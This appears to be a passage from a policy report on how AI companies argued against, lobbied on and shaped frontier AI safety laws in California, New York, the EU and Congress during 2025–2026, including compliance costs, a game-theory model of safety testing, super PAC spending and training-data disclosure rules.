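The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz speaks for start-ups, which it calls "Little Tech". Its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, argued in the Technology Policy Institute podcast interview *Little Tech, Big Challenges* that compliance costs burden small companies more, because they have to take engineers away from building their product. This is a good objection to a law that covers every developer, but the California and New York laws are not meant for small ones. Both set their revenue threshold for large frontier developers at $500 million a year. The European think tank interface reports that the drafters of the EU code expected its safety chapter to cover only 5 to 15 companies at a time.

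Legislators can still choose a poor test for which models a law covers. California and New York identify frontier models by the computing power used in training. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, has warned that this kind of test could cover harmless systems and miss smaller dangerous ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also advises against using such thresholds alone, but says training compute may be the most practical measure of its kind.

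The AI Alliance, which campaigned against the RAISE Act, argues that developers of open models, which anyone can download, cannot foresee and prevent every misuse. It called the bill's ban on "unreasonable risk" unworkable for such developers. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that within 18 months open models could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities that no government could control. He draws the opposite conclusion from the AI Alliance and would test the most capable models whether they are open or closed. Testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A law can require this testing without blaming the developer for everything strangers later do with the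 model, which would be unfair.

The most politically powerful argument is that regulating American companies would help China. In its advice on the government's AI plan, a16z warned that bad rules could mean "surrendering America's leadership position" to China. The argument's strength depends on how much a rule would slow American companies, and these companies have used it against very different rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the notes that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, took to a Senate hearing in 2018. The notes described American technology companies as a "key asset for America" and included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

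In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores, who sponsored the act in New York's legislature, replies that Wall Street did not move away after the state imposed cybersecurity rules on finance in 2017. This is a fair answer to companies that threaten to leave a state, but it does not answer the worry about China, because a Chinese developer can ignore New York's rules without moving.

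### What compliance might cost

Few people have tried to estimate the cost of frontier safety laws, and the estimates are rough.

| Rule | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Early version of New York's RAISE Act | 1,070 to 2,810 hours per developer in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year |
| Proposed federal reporting on the largest models | 5,000 hours a year for up to 15 companies together |
| California's AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions of all kinds | $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years |
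| EU AI Act | Up to 17% of an AI system's cost, or up to €400,000 for some types |

The RAISE Act figures come from *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* by Rinehart (2025), a critic of the bill who asked several language models to read it and estimate the work involved. Rinehart (2025) also used language models for the AB 1018 estimate, in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*. The federal figure in *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* comes from the Commerce Department and works out at about 333 hours each for 15 companies. Three industry groups told the department that it was much too low. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) collected the European figures from earlier studies. The European figures are weak evidence of what frontier rules would cost, because the AI Act covers many ordinary business systems.

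The 2,810 hours would cost about $283,000 at $100.61 an hour, the rate for lawyers in a California government study. That is under 0.06% of revenue for a company earning $500 million a year, and about 0.6% even if the true cost were ten times higher. The estimate excludes computing power for the tests and an auditor's fee, but the leading developers already pay for extensive tests of their own. Paperwork is a weak objection to these laws for the companies they cover, but a much stronger one to AB 1018, which Rinehart says would cover almost any computation a business performs.

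### Delay, liability and control

Critics suspect companies have other reasons for resisting. When OpenAI published a set of policy ideas in April 2026, some called it a cover for "regulatory nihilism" (Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*).

Delaying a model's release probably costs a developer more than regulatory paperwork does. If a new model would raise a company's $500 million annual revenue by 10%, holding it back for 30 days costs about $4 million, more than ten times the highest estimate of the cost of complying with the RAISE Act. The loss is greater if customers choose a rival's model during the delay. Amodei said in a February 2026 podcast interview that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder, Fortune reported. Investors presumably add to that pressure because they invested expecting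 growth.

Customers may not reward a developer enough for spending more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The supplier may invest too little in safety because the businesses keep part of the benefit. A law requiring more investment would then cost the supplier money, even if it made the whole industry better off.

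New legal duties also make developers easier to sue. Under the RAISE Act that Bores described, the state's attorney general could sue a developer for releasing a model that the developer's own tests had shown to be unreasonably dangerous. OpenAI's blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors" that would shield companies from responsibility for severe harm. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the blueprint states this only as a principle and leaves others to turn it into a workable standard.

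OpenAI has defended its control over releases most clearly. Under its blueprint, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took this position to Congress in June 2026 and asked for more money for government testing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026).

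The deadline protects developers from delays at an understaffed agency, which they reasonably fear. That same month, the government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure. But under OpenAI's plan, the evaluation matters only if CAISI can keep up with every release. A staff shortage would then favour the developer, even if the model were dangerous.

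### The testing race as a game

Bores describes how competition can shorten safety testing. Company A tests its model for six months, while Company B tests for three, launches first and takes some of A's customers. A then cuts its own testing to three months, then two, then one.

A simple game shows why neither company stops. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to test a model fully or skip the tests. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

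| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| **A skips** | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose whether to test their models for risks, and each gets a score, where higher is better. If B tests, A gets 10 by skipping the tests and 8 by testing. If B skips, A gets 4 by skipping and 2 by testing. A therefore does better by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both skip and get 4, although both would have got 8 if they had both tested. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the term for the leading developers' position.

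If a regulator imposes a fine of 3 on any developer that skips testing, a developer that skips gets 7 if the other tests and 1 if it doesn't. A developer that tests still gets 8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so both test. Each then gets 8 instead of 4, and neither pays the fine.

The fine has to be more than 2, which is what a developer gains by skipping. With a fine of 1, both developers would still skip and end up with 3 each, so a weak rule would leave them worse off than no rule. Rinehart calculated that fines under the early version of the RAISE Act would have started at about $5 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in $5 million in about four days. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework it published alongside Amodei's essay, would instead tie fines to global revenue and raise them for repeat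 offenders.

Real companies make this choice repeatedly and can watch each other, so they might restrain themselves without a regulator. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both race when that risk is low, but the leader holds back out of self-interest when it is high. At levels in between, either outcome is possible.

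This model supports outside rules for two reasons. First, the firms count only their own lost profits, so they may race even when the public would reject the risk. Second, restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its newest AI systems for a while, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Requiring companies to report on their internal AI systems could therefore help them restrain themselves.

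### Why oppose a rule that helps everyone?

A company may not believe that the simple game describes its position. The table shows the payoff a developer would get from obeying the rule under different beliefs. The first three rows use the payoffs above, and the last three each change one number for illustration.

| What the developer believes | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Its rival will test too | 4 | 8 |
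| Its rival is outside the rule's reach and will skip | 4 | 2 |
| Its rival will skip and escape the fine | 4 | 2 |
| Complying will cost it an extra 5 | 4 | 3 |
| It is ahead and would get 9 from an open race | 9 | 8 |
| The tests achieve little, so if both test, each gets 3 | 4 | 3 |

Hassabis's plan would partly address the argument about China in the second row by requiring foreign developers to pass the same tests to sell their most capable models in the United States. Those developers would still have an advantage in other countries.

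Doubts about enforcement have the same effect. If a regulator imposes a fine of 3 only half the time, a company that cheats loses 1.5 on average, which is less than the 2 it gains by cheating. The regulator would have to catch more than two in three cheats to deter them. Strict enforcement therefore helps honest companies as well as the public.

A developer in the lead may not want a rule that gives its rivals time to catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint means that the leader pauses while the firm behind keeps going. However, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led to unsafe development, so a rule may be most useful for restraining whichever firm is behind.

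Support for a safety rule can also depend on beliefs about risk, as the payoffs in that experiment show. Two players who always chose the safe option could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose the unsafe option could expect 68 each if they avoided a disaster that wiped out their points. Safety was therefore the better joint choice only if the risk of disaster was above about 13%. With these payoffs, an executive who put the risk at 5% would expect nearly 65 points from racing and see a safety rule as a loss. One who put it at 20% would expect about 54 and welcome the rule. Two companies that are equally selfish or equally public-spirited can disagree about regulation because they estimate the risk differently.

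### When large companies ask for regulation

Some critics worry instead that the biggest developers want rules because the rules would hurt smaller rivals. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for" the industry's benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies Stigler's argument to AI, where the technology changes fast, regulators know less than companies do, and a few firms have most of the resources.

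According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. He says these rules would shut out start-ups and open models.

The charge about start-ups does not fit the text of Anthropic's proposal very well. The proposal would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, from companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. It would exempt a typical start-up but cover Anthropic and its largest competitors. However, the full rules would also apply to a well-funded newcomer as it caught up, and to a large company that releases open models.

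Approval rules can favour large firms even if nobody intends it. *Certified Safe* (2024) notes that companies with many products tend to get approved faster and with less evidence, and that a small company may not be able to afford an expensive process. It says these burdens are easy to reduce. Hassabis expects the official label "Frontier Lab" to carry "significant prestige". Customers might also avoid companies without the label.

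Regulatory capture can make rules weaker as well as harsher. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) points out that capture can happen without corruption, because an industry has the expertise, its staff move in and out of government, and it decides which questions get discussed. Hassabis proposes that the industry pay most of the new testing body's costs and help develop its first tests. He also wants independent experts on the board and tests that the companies have not seen, which would help prevent capture.

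Opponents of regulation have influence too. Senior White House officials regularly call Andreessen Horowitz before any other outsider about technology policy that could affect AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). Groups outside the AI industry might also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI agency, predicts pressure from groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers and the healthcare industry. A large company's support for a rule is therefore poor evidence of whether the rule is good. It is more useful to look at whom the rule covers and who writes the tests.

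### How the companies differ, and how they have changed

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign. In 2026 the debate moved to binding American rules.

| Company | Position on binding rules in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compulsory outside testing, with government power to block a release |
| Google DeepMind | Voluntary testing at first, then a test that models must pass before release |
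| OpenAI | Compulsory government evaluation, but the developer decides on release |
| xAI | Elon Musk, its head, called DeepMind's plan "a good starting point" |
| Meta | Zuckerberg opposes restricting the most powerful AI to a few institutions |
| Andreessen Horowitz | A federal law that spares start-ups, and no restrictions on open models |

Anthropic has moved furthest towards regulation. In 2025 it supported transparency laws in California and New York, and by June 2026 Amodei wanted an agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. That power would cover only four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates AI research.

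Hassabis published his plan on 14 July 2026. He modelled it on FINRA, a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers would at first share models voluntarily up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The proposed body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reported Musk's praise for the plan and that Altman called it "thoughtful". Musk's praise committed xAI to little, and the company was suing California over the state's training-data law.

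OpenAI's position changed within a few months. The company published its blueprint in June, and Altman also proposed, in the Financial Times, an American-led international forum that would set standards and give access to AI to countries and companies that followed the rules. In July, Lehane was still warning of "chaos at the state level" and said that states should not conduct highly technical reviews. In September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), he asked Congress for mandatory rules and endorsed four Californian bills, one of which would set up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks. He acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the bills and said that a recent jump in AI capabilities had changed its mind. The company still prefers federal rules, and the September statement refers readers to the June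 blueprint, which leaves release decisions to developers.

Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have been more consistent. Zuckerberg wrote in The Wall Street Journal that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions", according to Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development*. Ben Horowitz, the venture firm's co-founder, opposed restrictions on open models that same month in *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). Both companies have commercial reasons to oppose such restrictions, since Meta has released open models and Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that build on them. But Meta employees were among the more than 1,200 AI workers who asked the government in July to help build tools for slowing AI development, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

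Companies may also have become more open to formal rules because the government had begun to act without any. After Anthropic's models were frozen, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, hoping to avoid the same treatment. Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call" and that Washington needed something more robust than improvised orders. He had been promoting his plan for months, so the episode cannot fully explain it. But companies that had once expected to be left alone without regulation now risked sudden orders, with no procedure for appealing them.

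## How have companies tried to stop or shape AI laws, and did it work?

Companies argue against rules they dislike, lobby legislators, support lawsuits against states and fund election campaigns. These efforts have weakened several laws, but by December 2026 companies had not won what many of them wanted most, a federal law that overrides state rules on AI. It is often hard to tell how much difference lobbying made, because politicians had other reasons for many of their decisions.

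### California's SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments instead, and its requests had the clearest effect of the campaign. It objected to letting the state penalise developers before any harm had occurred and to creating a state agency for frontier models. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, largely accepted both objections. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

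Newsom vetoed it anyway that September. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, credits the industry's lobbying campaigns for the veto, but Newsom had also heard objections from academics and senior California Democrats in Congress. He said the bill applied to models based on their size and cost and could miss smaller, equally dangerous ones. Companies had made the same argument, so his stated reason does not show who persuaded him.

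The companies' victory lasted a year, until Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 after asking a group of experts for advice. The law covers safety frameworks and incident reports but leaves out the earlier bill's audits and ban on release. According to The American Prospect, OpenAI and other technology firms helped weaken SB 53 too. This much milder law then became the model for New York's.

### New York's RAISE Act

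New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Over the next six months, two industry groups, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, was particularly active against the bill.

Instead of vetoing the bill, Hochul made her signature depend on changes to it, as New York governors can. In December, she proposed replacing the entire bill with text nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislators at first refused such a weak version, and City & State New York (2025) reports that they won some improvements before she signed on 19 December. Formally, she signed the legislature's original text on condition that it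 pass a replacement. She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

| | Passed in June 2025 | After the March 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
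| Safety document | A detailed "protocol" | A "framework" describing the developer's general approach |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| State oversight | No new office | A new office to receive reports |

Some change was likely even without lobbying. Hochul negotiates amendments of this kind on about one bill in seven, according to MultiState, but she rarely needs to replace a bill's entire text. San Francisco Public Press calls the 455-line amendment a "wholesale rewrite" and notes that it is more than twice as long as the law it replaced.

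SB 53 offers another explanation. Newsom signed it after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act but before Hochul acted on it, so she had a finished law to copy. Hochul said she wanted a "unified benchmark" for the two states, Andrews reported for the International Association of Privacy Professionals. A governor could reasonably want that without prompting from companies.

Hochul's draft also went further than one of the main lobbying groups wanted. Tech:NYC, which represents New York's technology companies, had told legislators that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, according to sources in Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. If lobbyists had dictated the text, it should have matched their requests more closely. However, Tech:NYC was only one of several groups, and national companies had more to gain from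 the same rules in both states.

Andrews writes that the changes followed industry pressure. Most likely, this pressure made Hochul want a milder law, and SB 53 then determined what that law contained. If so, part of the industry's influence in New York came from its earlier lobbying in California. Still, the groups that asked for a veto did not get one. The final law lets New York's attorney general punish violators and sets a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's. One of Transformer's sources saw little difference between a veto and Hochul's draft, but that description is too harsh for the final law.

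### Europe's delay

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, with many of its rules due to take effect later. Businesses complained that the rules overlapped with others and made it harder to compete with American and Asian rivals, and the European Commission proposed changes. EU governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, after nine hours of negotiation. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) describes the main changes:

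- Rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that police forces use or that help run critical infrastructure, would start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.
- The Act would no longer cover machinery, which has its own safety rules. Siemens and the Dutch company ASML had both called for this.
- A new ban would cover AI that makes sexually explicit images of people without their consent. It followed an outcry over images from xAI's chatbot Grok.

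The exemption for machinery is the best evidence of lobbying's influence, because it matches what particular companies requested. The evidence is less clear for the delay, because European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that explain how to comply with the high-risk rules, which gave legislators a practical reason to postpone the rules. Business pressure may have had more effect on the length of the delay, sixteen months, but nothing in the deal proves that.

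Judging by these changes, the companies that train frontier models gained less than critics implied when they told Reuters that Europe had caved in to "Big Tech". Siemens and ASML are industrial firms rather than frontier model developers. None of the changes Reuters lists removes a general-purpose model developer's duty to summarise its training data or assess serious risks, and the ban on explicit images is a new restriction. The technology trade group CCIA said the deal should have gone further.

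### The campaign to override state laws

A company that loses in one state can ask Congress to override the state's law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state rules that March, but Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium, as did many state officials, including Republican governors. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

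Republican leaders tried again that November to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but could not get the measure through Congress. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money. According to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), California had the most at stake because it had passed more AI regulations than any other state.

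Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, pointed out at the time that an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes two other approaches the administration has since tried, a White House plan for legislation in March and a draft statement from the Federal Trade Commission in July. In the draft, the commission argues that existing federal rules override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power.

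Six months after the order, some states were still pressing ahead with AI regulation, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

It is also unclear how much companies influenced the order. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for limits on political spending, argues in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that AI companies gained influence over policy by donating to Trump's inauguration. Those donations may well have bought access, but they cannot explain Trump's general hostility to AI regulation, because the Republican platform had promised to repeal President Biden's AI order before the 2024 election.

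### xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 addressed discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. It required developers and the companies that used their systems to disclose information and prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring, mortgage lending and college admissions. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

xAI sued to block the law on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case fifteen days later, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It argued that Colorado was violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection in two ways. The law made companies prevent unintentional differences in how their products affected people of different races and sexes, and it exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

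No court ruled on that argument. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that drops the compulsory bias audits and disclosures and takes effect in January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements.

Colorado changed its law 20 days after the federal government intervened in the lawsuit, but it would probably have done so in 2026 anyway. Legislators had already postponed the law once, in 2025, and the law firm Proskauer noted that efforts to amend it were under way when the government intervened. Colorado's attorney general, who would have had to enforce the law, was also sceptical of it, according to another law firm, Jenner & Block. The suit may have made legislators cut more of the law, or cut it sooner, but there is no good way to measure that.

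The case is weak evidence about whether a similar lawsuit could defeat SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because the department's argument depended on Colorado's rules about discrimination, and neither of the other laws has comparable rules. xAI's suit against California's training-data law raises different questions. The department helped xAI again in August, when it backed the company's challenge to a Minnesota ban on tools that create fake nude images, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026).

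### What Congress would want in return

The 2025 moratorium would have barred states from regulating AI and set no federal safety rules in place of state ones. The main 2026 proposals would each have given companies relief from state laws in exchange for new federal duties.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The draft would have required federal audits of the largest developers. According to a document from Trahan's office, it would also have cancelled California's law on disclosing training data.

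In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law as the bill's targets.

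In exchange for this relief, companies would face fairly strict enforcement. Large developers that broke the transparency rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also let the government block unsafe models while overriding state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

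Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the House bill as pending in committee, and it will expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will control the House in the next Congress. On 19 November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", in which a federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force.

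Letting states pass stricter laws would defeat much of the purpose of preemption for companies. A developer that wants a single national rulebook gains little if California can still add to it. Someone would also have to decide which laws count as stricter, which could be difficult if, for example, one law requires faster reports and another more detailed ones. The industry is therefore less likely to get a full override of state laws than it was in early 2025, when it might have got one without accepting any federal safety duties.

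### Two networks of super PACs

AI companies and their executives also tried to influence who would write the laws. They mostly gave to super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs dominated this spending in the 2026 midterms, each with one group supporting Democrats and another supporting Republicans.

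Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors.

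Public First wants stronger safeguards and set out to counter Leading the Future. Amodei gave it $1 million, according to Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit on condition that the money not go towards elections. That condition has a limited effect, since a gift that covers a group's other costs can free up money for campaigning.

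Reported totals for AI election spending vary widely, mostly because they count different things. Campaign Legal Center added up what the industry gave, including gifts to "dark money" groups, which do not have to name their donors. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports mid-August figures from technology writer Molly White's tracker. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) combines AI spending with that of the cryptocurrency industry, whose methods the AI groups copied.

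| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | White |
| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and dark money groups | Campaign Legal Center |
| $107 million | Money that AI-focused PACs had raised by mid-August | Chenoweth |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
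| $50.7 million | Spending by the two main networks in the primaries | Sledge |

The largest figure is the most misleading about AI because most of it is cryptocurrency money. White puts cryptocurrency's share at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI, close to the total that Stan reports. The gifts of over $180 million are also much larger than the amount that reached federal races. Some of the difference is money the groups had not spent, and some may have gone to state races, issue advertising, or running costs.

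Some of the money is hard to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

### Alex Bores and the general election

The most expensive contest was the June primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where the two networks fought over Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor. Sledge counts $21.3 million in spending for and against him, about 42% of everything the networks spent in the primaries. Stan gives slightly higher figures of more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

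Bores, a prominent advocate of regulation, lost as Leading the Future had wanted, though its spending may not have been the cause. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the network did not gain an obvious ally. Public First spent nearly twice as much on the losing side. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Bores told The Intercept that all this money drew more attention to AI as a political issue, which Leading the Future presumably did not intend.

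The networks were much more cautious in the general election. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, Sledge found. Campaign finance experts told him the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

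Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million, the most it spent on a competitive race, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican, for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans either network supported in the closest races also lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Altman had said before the vote that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

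### Why the results prove little

The money may have had an effect despite these defeats. Democrats did well across the country, and many voters were angry about data centres, the large computing sites that AI needs. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that this anger helped Democrats in important races. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. A Republican backed by AI money could have lost for either reason, and might have lost by more without the advertising. Or the money may have hurt her by linking her to an unpopular industry.

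Wins are no better as evidence, because a super PAC can choose races that its candidate is almost certain to win. White shows that candidates backed by Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network, won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Fairshake's 91% success rate across all 92 races therefore mostly reflects its choice of races.

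*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that, by the morning after the election, the side supported by AI and cryptocurrency groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result. But most of the money on the losing side came from cryptocurrency, so the losses are stronger evidence about that industry than about AI.

Measuring the effect of the spending would require comparing similar candidates in similar districts, some with the money and some without. The Bores race does not allow that comparison because both networks spent heavily on the same candidate.

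Election results could also miss the spending's most important effect if it deters legislators from proposing AI laws. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency groups' power in Congress comes from legislators' fear of them. A state legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8 million against Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill. Votes on preemption in the next Congress may provide somewhat better evidence, but they will also be hard to interpret, because super PACs tend to support candidates who already agree with them.

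## What have training-data disclosure laws brought to light?

California and the European Union both require developers to publish summaries of their training data, despite objections from the industry. Developers have published at least 80 in Europe alone, some from companies that had previously disclosed almost nothing about their data. Readers can now learn what broad kinds of material went into many models, but usually not whether a developer used a particular book, website or photograph, which is what authors and many other people want to know.

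### California's twelve topics

Governor Newsom signed the California law, AB 2013, in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians, even free of charge, must describe the training data on its website. It must do so again whenever it substantially changes the system, for instance by retraining it. The law covers systems released since January 2022. It exempts only certain security, aviation and defence systems, and Popular AI (2026) notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that it makes no exception for small companies or open models.

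Developers have to cover twelve topics:

- Three concern where the data came from: its sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and when the developer collected it.
- Five concern what the data contains: the types of data, the approximate number of data points, and whether it includes copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate information about consumers.
- Four concern how the developer used it: what purpose the data serves, how and why the developer cleaned it, when it first used the data, and whether it used synthetic data.

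California's AB 2013 requires only a "high-level summary", so a developer can address most of the required disclosures in a sentence. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the law never defines "high-level".

The vagueness came from a compromise. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how the bill changed in the legislature. The original version asked for a description of each dataset. Industry groups objected that this was hard to do and put trade secrets at risk, so legislators switched to a high-level summary, let developers give the number of data points as a range, and narrowed the bill from AI in general to generative AI. It is still unclear how far a developer can generalise. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup doubts that a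 single summary of all the datasets fits the law's purpose, since a developer could list several sources without indicating which data came from each.

AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own. The state's attorney general would probably have to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. The state Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the disclosure requirement. According to Shen and colleagues, private citizens can sue only if they lost money because the developer failed to disclose, and they cannot collect penalties. A novelist may have lost money because a developer copied her book, but it would be hard to show that she lost money because the developer didn't disclose the copying.

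### The European form

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The European Commission issued a form for this summary in July 2025, whereas California does not supply one for its disclosures.

| Part of the form | What the developer has to enter |
|---|---|
| Identity | Its own name, the model's name and the date the model reached the EU market |
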